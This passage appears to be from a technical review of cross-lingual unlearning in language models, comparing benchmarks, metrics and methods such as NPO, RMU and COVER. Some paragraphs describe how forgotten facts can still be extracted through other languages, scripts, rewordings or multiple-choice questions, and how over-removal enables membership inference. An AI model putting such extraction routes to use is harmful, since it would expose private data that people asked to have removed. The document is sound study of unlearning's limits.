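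Farashah and colleagues used URIEL, a database of language features, to test whether similarity between languages could explain how much of a fact survived. Syntactic distance correlated most strongly with the surviving probability, at 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method, so more of a fact tended to survive when the two languages differed more in grammar. The correlation was 0.22 to 0.30 for distance between inventories of speech sounds, and at most 0.17 for other phonological differences.

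A correlation of 0.40 accounts for 16 percent of the variation. Syntactic distance is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain any real asymmetry, and the large effect of Korean on English doesn't fit the pattern. The amount of pretraining data is no better as a general explanation. With GradDiff-KL, removing facts in Indonesian affected the other languages most, though Indonesian belongs to the lowest resource class in the experiment. With plain gradient difference, English had the largest effect.

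### A right answer that scores zero

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, found a case where the usual measures indicated forgetting that had not happened. They invented 40 people and gave each a gender, birthday, job, birthplace, religion, level of education and hobby. They wrote the questions and answers in English and translated them into German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, keeping the names in Latin letters. They trained Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining was mostly English, and Qwen2 7B until both reproduced the answers almost perfectly. Then they used gradient ascent or gradient difference to make the models unlearn part of the set in English.

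The answers were scored by exact match, which requires the reference sentence word for word, and by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order, even if other words come between them. On the people it was supposed to forget, Qwen2 scored zero on both in English, German, Korean and Russian, and 0.64 in Chinese. It also scored close to zero in those first four languages on the people it was supposed to remember, so the zeros don't by themselves show that forgetting transferred between languages.

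The model had started answering in Chinese. When asked in German about Melanie Ball's level of education, it correctly replied in Chinese that Ball had graduated from high school. The reply shared no words with the German reference sentence, so it scored zero on both measures.

To measure this language confusion, Hwang and colleagues introduced the N-gram-based Language-Mix score, or N-Mix. It cuts an answer into all its overlapping fragments of length $n$, a set written $S_n$, and has a program identify the language of each fragment $s$. The score is the percentage of fragments that are not in the language of the question $q$, averaged over four fragment lengths:

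$$\text{N-Mix} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=3}^{6}\frac{100}{|S_n|}\sum_{s \in S_n}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{lang}(s) \neq \text{lang}(q)\right]$$

An answer entirely in the language of the question scores 0, and the Chinese reply about Melanie Ball scores 100. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer contained the right information in any language. The table shows Qwen2's results on the forget set after unlearning in English with gradient difference.

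| Language of the question | Exact match | Right by content | N-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| English | 0.00 | 0.43 | 100 |
| German | 0.00 | 0.43 | 100 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 0.64 | 96 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 0.36 | 100 |

Llama 2 answered in the language of the question, with N-Mix scores below 1, and its exact-match scores roughly agreed with the judge's.

The content scores also need some caution. They are all multiples of one fourteenth, which fits a forget set of two people with seven questions each, so the Russian score would be five right answers. The attributes come from short lists, with two genders, three religions and three levels of education, and random guessing from those lists would get almost three of the fourteen right. Even the answer about Melanie Ball could have been a guess. The answers about the retained people are stronger evidence that the measures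 failed, because the judge marked at least 90 percent of them right in every language, while exact match had counted almost none as right in four of the languages.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the model switched languages because that was an easy way to lower the loss. Gradient ascent in English penalizes an English sentence, so a model that can express the same content in Chinese can avoid the penalty without losing the content. Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained on a different set of five languages, similarly answered English questions in Spanish.

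This explains the results for the English questions better than the results for the others. No forget example was in German, Korean or Russian, so training didn't penalize Qwen2 for answering in those languages. The retain term of gradient difference should also have kept English answers in English, but adding it changed the scores by at most 0.01.

Whatever made the model switch languages, English questions led it to content that it expressed in Chinese. This would not happen if the model stored a strictly separate copy of each fact for each language. The same applies to the invented authors, where models answered in the language the facts were taught in.

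Farashah and colleagues' results may contain the same error, because they measured the probability of a fixed sentence in the language of the question. In one of their examples, a model answered an Indonesian question in English after unlearning in Indonesian with gradient difference.

Even in the language used for unlearning, a low probability for the right answer may not mean that the fact is gone. TOFU's ratio between the probabilities of wrong and right answers was 0.48 in English before unlearning and 0.67 for the retain-only model. Unlearning in English with gradient difference reduced the probability of the right answer to zero but raised this ratio only to 0.51. The right answer was still more probable than wrong ones, by nearly the same ratio as before, which looks like suppression. In Korean, Russian and Farsi, the same method moved the ratio at least three quarters of the way to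 the retain-only value.

### Languages that nobody taught

Two later benchmarks from the group that discovered the language switching leave some languages out of both training and unlearning. Because the people in the facts are invented, anything the model knows about them in those languages must come from the languages it was taught in. Both benchmarks remove the facts in all the taught languages at once, so they test whether this also removes the knowledge that has spread to the other languages.

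Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, taught Llama 3.1 8B about 200 invented people in eight languages and held out Afrikaans and Spanish. They argue that scoring each language separately can't show whether a fact is gone, so they score each fact across languages. The forgetting score of fact $i$ is

$$S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} s_{i,l},$$

where $L$ is a set of languages and $s_{i,l}$ is either the probability of the right answer in language $l$ or a judge's verdict of 1 or 0. The Knowledge Separability Score measures how well $S_i$ tells forgotten facts from retained ones. In its main form, it is the chance that a randomly chosen fact from the forget set has a higher forgetting score than a randomly chosen retained fact, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

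After NPO on 1 percent of the people, the probability version of this score was 0.99 in the taught languages and 0.70 in the held-out ones. Hwang and colleagues conclude that unlearning is harder in held-out languages. But the score also depends on how well the model knew the retained facts in those languages. If the model could hardly answer questions in Afrikaans about anyone, no unlearning method could separate the forgotten people from the retained ones, even if it removed the forget set completely.

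Their Knowledge Persistence Score addresses survival more directly. For two languages, it takes the forget-set facts that the model gets wrong in $l_1$ and counts how many it still gets right in $l_2$:

$$\text{ps}(l_1, l_2) = \frac{\text{facts wrong in } l_1 \text{ and right in } l_2}{\text{facts wrong in } l_1}$$

With NPO and the smallest forget set, this measure averaged 0.15 between taught languages and 0.10 from taught to held-out languages. With gradient ascent on 5 percent of the people, it reached 0.88 between taught languages, so a fact that seemed lost in one language was usually still available in another.

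The persistence score alone fits either view of storage. Comparing it with the share of all forget-set facts that the model still gets right in $l_2$ could help decide between them. If unlearning removes independent copies, facts lost in German should be no more likely than others to be lost in Tamil, and the two figures should be about equal. If it removes a common record, the persistence score should be much lower. The comparison would have to allow for some facts being harder to remove than others in every language, which would also lower the score.

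In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 12 languages and varied which ones they taught the facts in. In one setting, they taught and removed the facts in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, which all use the Latin alphabet, and tested Spanish, Latvian, Chinese and Urdu as untaught languages. In the other, they taught and removed them in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai, and tested English, Latvian, Korean and Urdu. They note that earlier benchmarks, including *FAME* (Savelli and colleagues, 2025), score each language separately and don't test knowledge that has spread between languages.

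The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on the forget set before and after NPO, for forget sets of two and ten people. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers by content.

| Model and taught languages | Taught languages, two people | Untaught languages, two people | Taught languages, ten people | Untaught languages, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Latin alphabet | 100 → 83 | 77 → 68 | 100 → 100 | 79 → 78 |
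| Gemma 3 12B, other scripts | 100 → 80 | 79 → 69 | 100 → 98 | 79 → 78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Latin alphabet | 100 → 57 | 43 → 26 | 100 → 99 | 41 → 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, other scripts | 99 → 9 | 27 → 5 | 100 → 54 | 24 → 21 |

The starting scores show that the facts had spread. Many attributes come from short lists, such as four seasons or five tastes, but guessing from them would get only about 10 percent right.

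When unlearning targeted two people, the untaught languages lost nearly as large a share of their right answers as the taught ones. Qwen2.5 lost 43 percent in the taught Latin-alphabet languages and 39 percent in the untaught ones. We would expect this if both groups depend on the same stored facts. The result differs from the one for the false news stories, where unlearning in the teaching language alone left the English answers in place. In that experiment, though, the model had learned the rest of each story in English.

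Some of the loss in untaught languages may be general damage. When Qwen2.5 was taught in the other scripts, its separability score after NPO was 6 percent below the reference model's in the taught languages and 32 percent below in the untaught ones. But Hwang and colleagues also trained the reference model on the retained facts in the untaught languages, so a model taught in only four languages would probably score lower in those languages even after perfect removal.

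One of their examples gives a different kind of evidence about how facts are stored. They asked Gemma in English about a man whose biggest fear was wolves. Before unlearning, it answered with the English word. After unlearning, it still answered in English but used "lobos", the Spanish word for wolves. Neither setting taught any facts in Spanish, so the model can't have taken the word from a memorized Spanish answer. It must have translated the fact into Spanish itself, which supports the idea that the model stores one shared fact and words it separately in each language. Some of its mixed-language answers were wrong, though. It called the same man's mother, who was a teacher, a gardener, using the Portuguese word.

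### How much of the difference comes from the copies

In the last table, forgetting depended heavily on the size of the forget set. Gemma lost a sixth or more of its right answers in the taught languages when the forget set contained two people, and almost none when it contained ten. The researchers chose training settings that kept about 90 percent of the model's probability on retained facts, and this limit allowed less forgetting when there were more people to forget. A benchmark with a large forget set could therefore show little transfer of forgetting between languages only because the model had forgotten little in any language.

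The ten-language experiment by Farashah and colleagues and the five-language experiment by Xiang and colleagues both removed facts about two TOFU authors, so the amount removed doesn't complicate the comparison. Both also tested Russian after removal in English. Xiang and colleagues had taught the facts only in Russian, and Gemma lost 60 of its 90 points while Qwen lost 10 of 95. Farashah and colleagues used Aya, which had learned the facts in both languages. It lost 17 percent of its access to them in Russian with NPO, 55 percent with gradient difference and 67 percent with GradDiff-KL. The loss varies across almost the whole range depending on the model or method, so these figures can't show how also teaching the facts in English affected it.

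The results for NPO alone hint that unlearning transfers less between languages when a fact was taught in all of them. In the single-language experiment, NPO lowered the score in the teaching language by an average of 27 points from about 90, or roughly 30 percent. In the ten-language experiment, it removed 10 percent of the access in other languages. Transfer could be weaker because the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each language, or because parallel teaching adds routes to a single shared fact.

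The two experiments also used different measures, which can't easily be converted into each other. In *μ²-Bench*, NPO roughly halved the probability of the right answers for Gemma in the Latin-alphabet setting, but the model still answered 83 percent of the questions correctly. For Qwen2.5 in the other setting, the probability fell by about 60 percent, and the model answered only 9 percent correctly. A model with a probability ratio of 0.4 can therefore still answer most questions correctly, or hardly any.

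Researchers could isolate the effect of the extra versions by teaching one model about some authors only in Russian and about others in both Russian and English, removing them all in a single English run, and then asking about them in Russian. The model, method, measure and set size would be the same for both groups.

Parallel teaching seems to have caused Qwen2's complete switch to Chinese. When Hwang and colleagues taught Qwen2 the 40 profiles only in English and then removed some of them in English, it kept answering in English, with an N-Mix score of 0.13. It could presumably still write Chinese as well as before, but it had not been taught answers about these people in Chinese.

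## Changing only the script or the wording, and testing 174 language varieties

If a model can still recall a fact in Hindi after unlearning it in English, it may store a separate Hindi copy. Or the unlearning may have changed only how the model responds to text that resembles the forget set. Researchers can test for the second possibility without switching languages, by rewording an English question or writing a Hindi question in Roman letters.

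### Hindi in two scripts

People write Hindi both in its own script, Devanagari, and in Roman letters. Skow and colleagues ran 16 unlearning experiments to compare the two scripts, using two model families and two methods. Half of the experiments used questions in Devanagari, and half used romanized versions of the same questions. All the answers were in Devanagari.

One question is about the genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. Unlearning with romanized questions lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when this question was romanized, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari. Skow and colleagues don't give the retain-only model's probability for this question, but any value up to 0.5 would put residual access between 94 and 97 percent.

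Both probabilities are for the same Devanagari sentence, so the model still stored the fact and could still generate it. Unlearning must have suppressed the fact by changing how the model gets from the romanized question to the answer.

The average over 318 facts is stronger evidence than a single example. Skow and colleagues measured how much unlearning lowered the natural logarithm of the answer's probability, both for questions in the script used for unlearning and for questions in the other script. The average drop was larger in the script used for unlearning, by 8.26 for RMU and by 6.05 for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its original version. A difference of 6.05 means that unlearning divided the probability by a number about 420 times as large in that script.

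However, this average doesn't show how much access was left in the other script. The logarithms for Abera's genre fell by more than 6.2 and by 0.03, which gives a difference close to the SimNPO average. Falls of 9 and 3 would give a similar difference, but a fall of 3 makes the answer 20 times less probable, which is a lot of forgetting. These runs also lasted a fixed 100 training steps, so some may have kept lowering the matching probability long after the model stopped giving the answer. Skow and colleagues do describe removal in the other script as weak, in both directions.

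### The same language in different words

The evidence on wording is less dramatic. Skow and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reword 4,000 English TOFU questions using 24 types of change, such as switching to the passive voice or moving a clause, with a 25th category that left the question unchanged for comparison. Their example asks for the full name of an author born in Baku on a given date. An unlearned model gave the right answer a probability of 0.827 when the question began with "Tell me" and put the place first, and 0.621 when it began with "What is" and put the date first. Without the probabilities before unlearning, we can't tell whether unlearning affected one wording more than the other or whether the first wording already gave the right answer a higher probability.

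The same problem affects the ranking of paraphrase types. Questions reworded with a modal verb, such as "can" or "could", ranked first after unlearning in all three model families. The right answer was more probable with these wordings than with competing ones in 68 percent of comparisons, down from 78 percent before unlearning, so unlearning reduced their advantage. An attacker could use the ranking to choose the best wordings for getting a forgotten fact out of a model, but it doesn't show that unlearning affected those wordings less.

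Larger changes in the form of the question give clearer results. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, trained a model to refuse questions about real people it knew from pretraining, such as Stephen King, and then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. It fell by 58 percent for ordinary questions, 34 percent for fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5 percent for multiple-choice questions. Using gradient ascent on ordinary text instead lowered the probability by 49 percent for fill-in-the-blank sentences but only 20 percent for multiple-choice questions.

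Choosing the right letter in a multiple-choice question requires a model to retrieve the fact, but not to write the words that unlearning made improbable. The fill-in-the-blank result rules out more explanations, because forgetting weakened by two fifths even though the language, the script and the words of the answer all stayed the same.

Shao and colleagues found no such weakening. They removed facts using one wording of each question and then tried three others, and scores on the forget set changed by between −3.7 and +1.6 percentage points. Their rewordings altered the questions less than turning them into blanks to fill would have. More importantly, all six methods had pushed the score in the unlearning language below that of the retain-only model. On a measure of word overlap, the unlearned models scored between 0.02 and 0.15, compared with 0.21 for the retain-only model. A model in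 that state will do badly however the question is worded, so we can't infer from this result what happens when unlearning stops at the right point.

Together, these tests show that narrow unlearning can explain at least some leaks on its own. If training can suppress a fact for questions but leave it nearly intact for multiple choice, a correct answer to a Hindi question after English unlearning is weak evidence that the model stores a separate Hindi copy of the fact.

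### Whether a new script acts like a new language

Someone who favors separate copies could reply that romanized Hindi is almost another language to the model. A model reads text as tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words, and the two scripts of Hindi share very few of them. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers. Learning facts in one copy did not help a model answer questions in the other. So a difference in tokens alone can keep a model from sharing facts between two otherwise identical languages.

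Studies of models' internals give the reply mixed support. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined units that respond mainly to one language. Native-script and romanized text activated largely different sets of these units, with an overlap usually below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers chose the units because they respond to particular languages, and there is no reason why facts should be stored in them. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) reports that when a model is about to write a Hindi word in Devanagari, romanized pieces of the word first appear in its middle and upper layers, which suggests that the two scripts share some processing.

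The design of the Hindi experiment answers much of this objection. Before unlearning, the model gave the correct Devanagari answer to the romanized question with a probability of 0.538. If it stored a separate copy of the fact for romanized Hindi, we would not expect romanized questions to produce a Devanagari answer so readily. After unlearning, Devanagari questions could still produce that answer, so the most natural interpretation is that the model stores one answer, which questions in either script can reach.

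English and Hindi may not be related in the same way. A difference in script can cause failures unrelated to language. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) found accuracy 13 percent lower when two languages didn't share a script, partly because models failed to match names across scripts. That could explain part of the gap between English and Hindi, but none of the gap between English and German, which share a script. Lizzo and Heck found that forgetting in English carried over to romanized Hindi better than to Hindi in Devanagari, so script seems to add a separate barrier. Tests that reword the English question avoid this problem because most of the tokens stay the same, but they show smaller and less consistent leaks.

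### Teaching in one language and testing 173 others

The main experiment by Skow and colleagues tests whether forgetting transfers on a much larger scale. They translated TOFU into 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of them low-resource, and used small models from three families (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3). In each family, they taught the facts to 27 models, each in a different language, for a total of 81. Unlearning each of these with three methods produced 243 more models, and another 44 came from Aya models taught in three languages at once. They compared every taught model with its own retain-only model.

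Before any unlearning, teaching raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.82 when the question and answer were both in the teaching language. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when the answer was in that other language too. This last gain ranged from 0.14 for Aya to 0.03 for Llama. Llama has little ability in some of these languages. In Igbo and Yoruba, it scored 26 percent on a reading test where guessing would score 25 percent.

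The difference between 0.47 and 0.09 suggests that models reach a fact more easily than they express it in a new language, but both numbers are somewhat misleading. In the first case, the model had been trained on the exact answer sentence, and the scoring supplies the correct preceding words before testing each next one. Part of the gain may come from the model completing a sentence it has memorized. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows how much supplied words can help, finding that an unlearned model gave the forgotten answer about 90 percent of the time once the opening of the reply was filled in. In the second case, a model may have stored the fact and still give a low probability to one particular translation of it.

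### What the three methods removed

A fair comparison of unlearning methods has to hold constant how much each one removes in the unlearning language, which Farashah and colleagues' ten-language experiment did not do. To apply their 95 percent rule, Skow and colleagues saved each model at short intervals and kept the first version that reached

$$\frac{p_{FT} - p_t}{p_{FT} - p_O} \geq 0.95,$$

where $p_t$ is the average probability of the right answers at training step $t$, and the other symbols are the ones in the formula for residual access. The left side is simply 1 minus residual access. If the fine-tuned model gives the right answers a probability of 0.85 and the retain-only model gives them 0.05, training stops once the probability is down to 0.09. Suppose Turkish questions then have a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.45 before unlearning and 0.05 for the retain-only model. Half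 of the access in Turkish is still there, and it can't be because the method did too little in the language it trained on.

The next table shows the percentage of access each method removed. The last row gives the access left in the language that kept the most, averaged over models.

| Measure | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, question and answer in the unlearning language | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.2 |
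| Removed, question in another language | 91.0 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| Removed, question and answer in another language | 81.8 | 110.5 | 63.5 |
| Share of other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0 | 71.1 | 18.0 |
| Left in the worst language | 49.2 | 26.2 | 75.4 |

Changing only the language of the question left less than a tenth of the access in place. Training had made the answer sentence in this test improbable, so it is perhaps unsurprising that it stayed improbable when the question changed, though the Hindi example shows that this doesn't always happen. When the answer was also in another language, RMU left more than a third of the access in place, and three quarters in the worst language.

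For RMU, the worst language was Russian in 27 of 70 models and English in another 10, although we might expect it to be one that the model barely knows. SimNPO had no such regular exception. Kannada was worst in five models, all of them Llama. For gradient difference, North Levantine Arabic, Russian and Simplified Chinese were each worst in four models. In 12 models, no language kept more access than the retain-only model had. A developer who checks only a few major languages, or only low-resource ones, could therefore miss the largest leak.

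Skow and colleagues also report that the languages gaining the most from teaching lose the most from unlearning, with rank correlations as high as 0.99. Much of this correlation follows from how gain and loss are defined. The gain is the fine-tuned probability minus the original one, and the loss is the fine-tuned probability minus the one after unlearning. If the original probability and the one after unlearning are both close to zero, the gain and the loss are nearly the same number. The correlations are lowest, between 0.35 and 0.74, for RMU with both question and answer in another language, which is also where the most access remained.

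### Removal above 100 percent

Removal above 100 percent means negative residual access. Gradient difference averaged 110.5 percent removal in languages it hadn't trained on, even though the runs stopped at the right point in the unlearning language.

Dividing by small numbers can cause part of the excess. Suppose teaching raised the probability in one language to 0.15, when the retain-only model is at 0.10. If unlearning lowers it to 0.05, removal is 200 percent, although the probability has fallen by only 0.10. An average can also hide leaks, since one language at 140 percent and another at 81 percent would average 110.5 percent. Gradient difference can therefore average above 100 percent and still leave 26 percent of the access in the worst language.

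Large overshoots usually come with damage to knowledge the model should keep. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, NPO lowered the word overlap for facts the model should forget from 0.77 to 0.08. The retain-only model scored 0.21, so this is a removal of 123 percent. In languages not used for unlearning, the score for facts the model should keep fell from 0.76 to 0.39.

Removing too much can reveal what the developer tried to hide. Shao and colleagues tested this with membership inference, which uses a model's behavior to guess whether an item was in its training data. Their score is the probability that the test ranks a training item as more likely to be training data than an item the model was never trained on, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The retain-only model scored 0.46, but after NPO one version of the test gave 0.20. The forgotten items now tended to rank below items that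 were never in the training data, so anyone who knew this could pick them out by reversing the guess.

### When the model learned the fact in six languages

All the models in the table above learned the facts in a single language. Skow and colleagues also taught models the facts in six languages and used SimNPO to remove them in one, with the same 95 percent rule. Averaged over the unlearning languages, the models kept 72 to 88 percent of their access to the facts in the other five, depending on the model and the set of languages. When a model had learned the facts only in the unlearning language, it kept about 18 percent of its access in the other languages after SimNPO.

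The comparison isn't perfect, because it compares five taught languages with all the untaught ones in which the model had gained enough access to the facts to measure. But the models, method, facts and stopping rule are nearly the same, and the difference is far too large to be noise. Teaching a fact directly in German evidently gives the model something it uses to answer German questions that unlearning in Turkish mostly doesn't affect.

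Separate copies would explain this, and so would practice in reading the German question and wording the German answer. Having seen the fact in more versions seems a less likely explanation. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models facts about invented people in English, using either one sentence per fact or several paraphrases. Models taught with paraphrases could use the facts more flexibly, yet removing the facts did less damage to their other knowledge. If each extra version created another copy, we would expect removal to become harder. Learning facts in several languages therefore seems to divide a model's knowledge in a way that learning them in several paraphrases doesn't.

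So narrow unlearning explains how a fact can survive without a separate copy, but by itself it doesn't explain why, in the multilingual results, facts survive so much better in languages where the model learned them directly.

### Choosing languages by internal similarity

One remedy is to unlearn in every language that the model was taught in. With six languages, this reduced the share of answers that revealed the whole fact from 55 percent, after unlearning in English alone, to 14 percent. But the share of gibberish answers rose from 3 to 17 percent. Skow and colleagues therefore looked for a set of three languages that would cover the other three as well as possible. Their method, COVER, chooses the set without using any of the facts to be removed in the other three languages.

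It starts from harmless questions translated into all the languages. For each question $i$ in language $s$, it compares the model's activations with those for the same question in language $t$, and with those for the most similar other question in $t$:

$$\delta_{s \to t}(i) = \text{sim}(i_s, i_t) - \max_{j \neq i}\, \text{sim}(i_s, j_t).$$

If an English question has a similarity of 0.8 to its Hindi translation and 0.7 to the nearest other Hindi question, the margin is 0.1. A large average margin means that the model represents a question and its translation as the same question, rather than representing all Hindi questions alike. A simple version of the method scores each uncovered language by its largest margin with any chosen language, and picks the three languages that make the average score highest. COVER adds a scoring rule fitted to 180 earlier unlearning results.

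On two new sets of invented authors, with models taught in English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, COVER left 8 to 27 percent less access in the uncovered languages than the average set of three languages did. The gain was largest for Aya and smallest for Llama. For Aya and Qwen, the simple version picked the same languages as COVER, so the improvement came from internal similarity alone. On one author set, however, reusing the languages that had worked best on earlier facts helped Llama about three times as much as COVER did.

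Picking the strongest languages one at a time is less reliable. English was the best single choice in eight of nine tests, but the best set of three often left it out. In one set of runs with Aya and Qwen, taught in six languages with varied scripts, the best three were Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, and the worst were English, Spanish and Chinese. This may be partly because the score covers only the languages not used for unlearning. If a model easily forgets English facts after unlearning in other languages, leaving English out of a set will raise its score.

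Better choices also slightly reduced leaks in the answers that models wrote. In a test with the varied scripts, 26 percent of Aya's answers gave away the whole fact with the better choices, compared with 29 percent with other sets of three. The shares were 25 and 27 percent for Qwen, and 26 and 29 percent for Llama.

The gains were smaller again on real text. Skow and colleagues used 100 news documents, with human translations in eight languages, from LORELEI, a collection made for emergencies in places whose languages have few digital resources. COVER reduced access in the uncovered languages by 6.1 percent for Aya and 2.6 percent for Qwen when the test began at the start of a document, and by 2.0 and 0.9 percent when it began in the middle. The reported percentage-point differences imply that an average choice of languages left about three quarters of the access for Aya and nearly nine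 tenths for Qwen, so forgetting barely spread to begin with. The models also became worse at reproducing documents they were supposed to keep.

Predictions of where forgetting would spread had modest success. They used harmless questions, so they can't depend on how the model learned any particular forgotten fact. For sets of three drawn from the low-resource group, rankings on two unrelated groups of authors also agreed closely, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.95. These results suggest that forgetting spreads along connections that already exist between languages in the model. If every language handled its facts in complete isolation, similarity between their activations shouldn't predict what unlearning removes.

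However, COVER measures the model's state at the end of the question, before it has written any of the answer. Similar states at that point suggest that two languages share the steps for reading a question, so a change to those steps would affect both. That prediction would hold whether the steps led to one shared record of the fact or could reach several records.

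## Removing what models learned in pretraining

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers taught a model some facts and then removed them. But the addresses, book passages and dangerous details that people want developers to remove entered the model during pretraining. Experiments on such knowledge come closest to the practical question, but they are the hardest to interpret, because outsiders usually can't find out in which languages, or how often, a given fact appeared in the pretraining data. For example, researchers have tried to make Llama 2 forget Wilhelm Wattenbach, a nineteenth-century German historian. The model may have learned about him from English text, German text or both. If it could still answer German questions about him after unlearning in English, the result would mean something different in each case.

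Training a retain-only model is also impractical, since it would mean repeating pretraining. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as the model's score on similar text outside the forget set, or the score that guessing would give.

### Sentences the models may never have read

Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, ran what they believe was the first study of unlearning in several languages. They tested two sizes each of XGLM and BLOOM, two families of open multilingual models, up to 3 billion weights. Each forget set contained 32 items, each in nine or ten languages. When they unlearned with English data alone, BLOOM's scores in the other languages barely fell. They concluded that existing methods don't transfer between languages, and that sensitive information could remain available in less common languages.

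This result comes from sentences in FLORES-200, a benchmark for machine translation. The measure is memorization accuracy, the share of a sentence's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the ones before:

$$\text{MA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) = x_t\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in sentence $x$. Despite the measure's name, a model can score well above zero on a sentence it has never seen, because grammar and context make many words predictable.

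Before unlearning, the smallest XGLM scored 34.6 percent on the English forget set and 35.4 percent on other English sentences from the same benchmark. The other three models also did slightly worse on the English forget set. So there is no sign that any of the four models had memorized the sentences they were supposed to forget.

If the models had never read these sentences, a retain-only model would score about the same as the original, and there would be nothing to remove. Choi and colleagues' method brought the smallest XGLM down to 19.3 percent in English, far below its score on other sentences. The English-only run tested whether making an English sentence improbable also makes its translations improbable. None of the three views of storage gives much reason to expect that, because the next word of a French sentence depends largely on the French words before it. The lack of transfer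 is therefore very weak evidence that models store separate copies of facts.

### Facts the models did know

The second test in the same study uses real facts from BMLAMA-53, a set of fill-in-the-blank statements about things such as which country Paris is the capital of. A model gets a point if it ranks the right answer first. Before unlearning, BLOOM-3B got 16 of the 32 forget-set facts right in English, 9 in French and 3 in Hindi, so in some languages there was little to remove.

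For these facts, Choi and colleagues don't report how English-only unlearning affected the other languages. They removed the facts in all nine languages together, using a method they call LingTea. Like the simpler methods, LingTea uses gradient ascent on the forget set. For the retain set, it mixes two kinds of training, one that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model and one that trains on the text in the ordinary way:

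$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}} + (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The weight $\kappa$ is the original model's average confidence in the tokens of the sentence. If $\kappa$ is 0.6 for an English sentence and 0.1 for a Swahili one, copying the original model counts for 60 percent of the retain loss in English and 10 percent in Swahili. The reasoning is that the original model's predictions are less reliable in languages it learned badly. LingTea picks a language at random for each training item, so covering ten languages takes about as long as covering one.

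The next table shows the percentage of forget-set facts that each model got right before and after LingTea.

| Model | English | Five high-resource languages | Catalan, Hindi and Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 28.1 → 25.0 | 13.8 → 5.4 | 18.8 → 10.8 |
| XGLM-2.9B | 34.4 → 14.6 | 15.6 → 6.9 | 25.0 → 12.8 |
| BLOOM-560M | 31.3 → 9.4 | 18.8 → 6.9 | 10.4 → 5.6 |
| BLOOM-3B | 50.0 → 19.8 | 24.4 → 6.3 | 14.6 → 6.9 |

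Most of these drops don't help us choose between the views of storage, because every view predicts losses in all languages when the training covers all of them. But the smallest XGLM went from four right answers to none in French while keeping eight of nine in English, even though the forget set included English. Two simpler methods also left its English score almost unchanged. The English facts could be removed, since the English score fell to 5 percent when the researchers applied LingTea to one language at a time. That run badly damaged the model, though, raising its perplexity on other English statements from 153 to 1,249.

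If one record served every language, we wouldn't expect a fact to disappear in French and stay in English, so this result counts slightly against strict shared storage. But four facts is a very small sample, and the four that the model knew in French may not be among the nine it knew in English. Random sampling also meant that only about a ninth of the training was in English.

### Stereotypes and the answer "Unknown"

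Farashah and colleagues found that forgetting invented authors was mostly specific to one language, but they got a very different result with stereotypes that Aya-Expanse had learned in pretraining. They turned SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes about people from 178 countries, into multiple-choice questions in the same ten languages. In one question, the model must identify a person described only as wealthy. The options are a nationality that fits a stereotype, three that don't, and "Unknown". Training penalized the stereotyped answer and rewarded "Unknown".

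After unlearning in English, the model chose stereotyped answers much less often in all ten languages. NPO gave similar results. Unlearning in other languages also often carried over, to varying degrees. Farashah and colleagues attribute this to representations that the languages share.

The languages must share something for the training to carry over, but it need not be the stereotype. "Unknown" is the right answer to these questions whether or not a model associates a nationality with wealth. A model could do well by learning to pick "Unknown" whenever a question gives too little information about a person, while keeping every stereotype it had. Such suppression would work in any language where the model recognizes the type of question.

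The training supports this reading. The researchers had to penalize the model for drifting from the original model on general questions, because otherwise it also gave neutral answers to unrelated questions. If neutral answers spread so easily to other topics, they could easily spread to other languages.

The comparison with the invented authors suggests the same thing. NPO removed only about a tenth of the access to facts about those authors in languages left out of training. With the stereotypes, it affected all ten languages, although the researchers used a quarter of the learning rate and made one pass through the data instead of five. The stereotype set was probably much larger than the 40 questions about authors, so the amounts of training may not have differed as much as these settings suggest. Still, only the stereotype training gave the model a replacement answer that was available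 in every language.

"Unknown" answers in Japanese rose sharply almost regardless of which language was used for unlearning, but so did the model's perplexity on ordinary Japanese text. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect a general disruption of the model's Japanese. The researchers also point out that the original model showed different amounts of bias in different languages, which makes it hard to compare how much the unlearning transferred.

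Removing "Unknown" from the options would be a better test. If the model then chose the stereotyped nationality as often as it did before unlearning, the stereotype would still be there. Researchers could also ask questions in the same form that have an answer, for example about a person who holds a South Korean passport. A model that still chose "Unknown" would have learned to give that answer rather than lost the stereotype.

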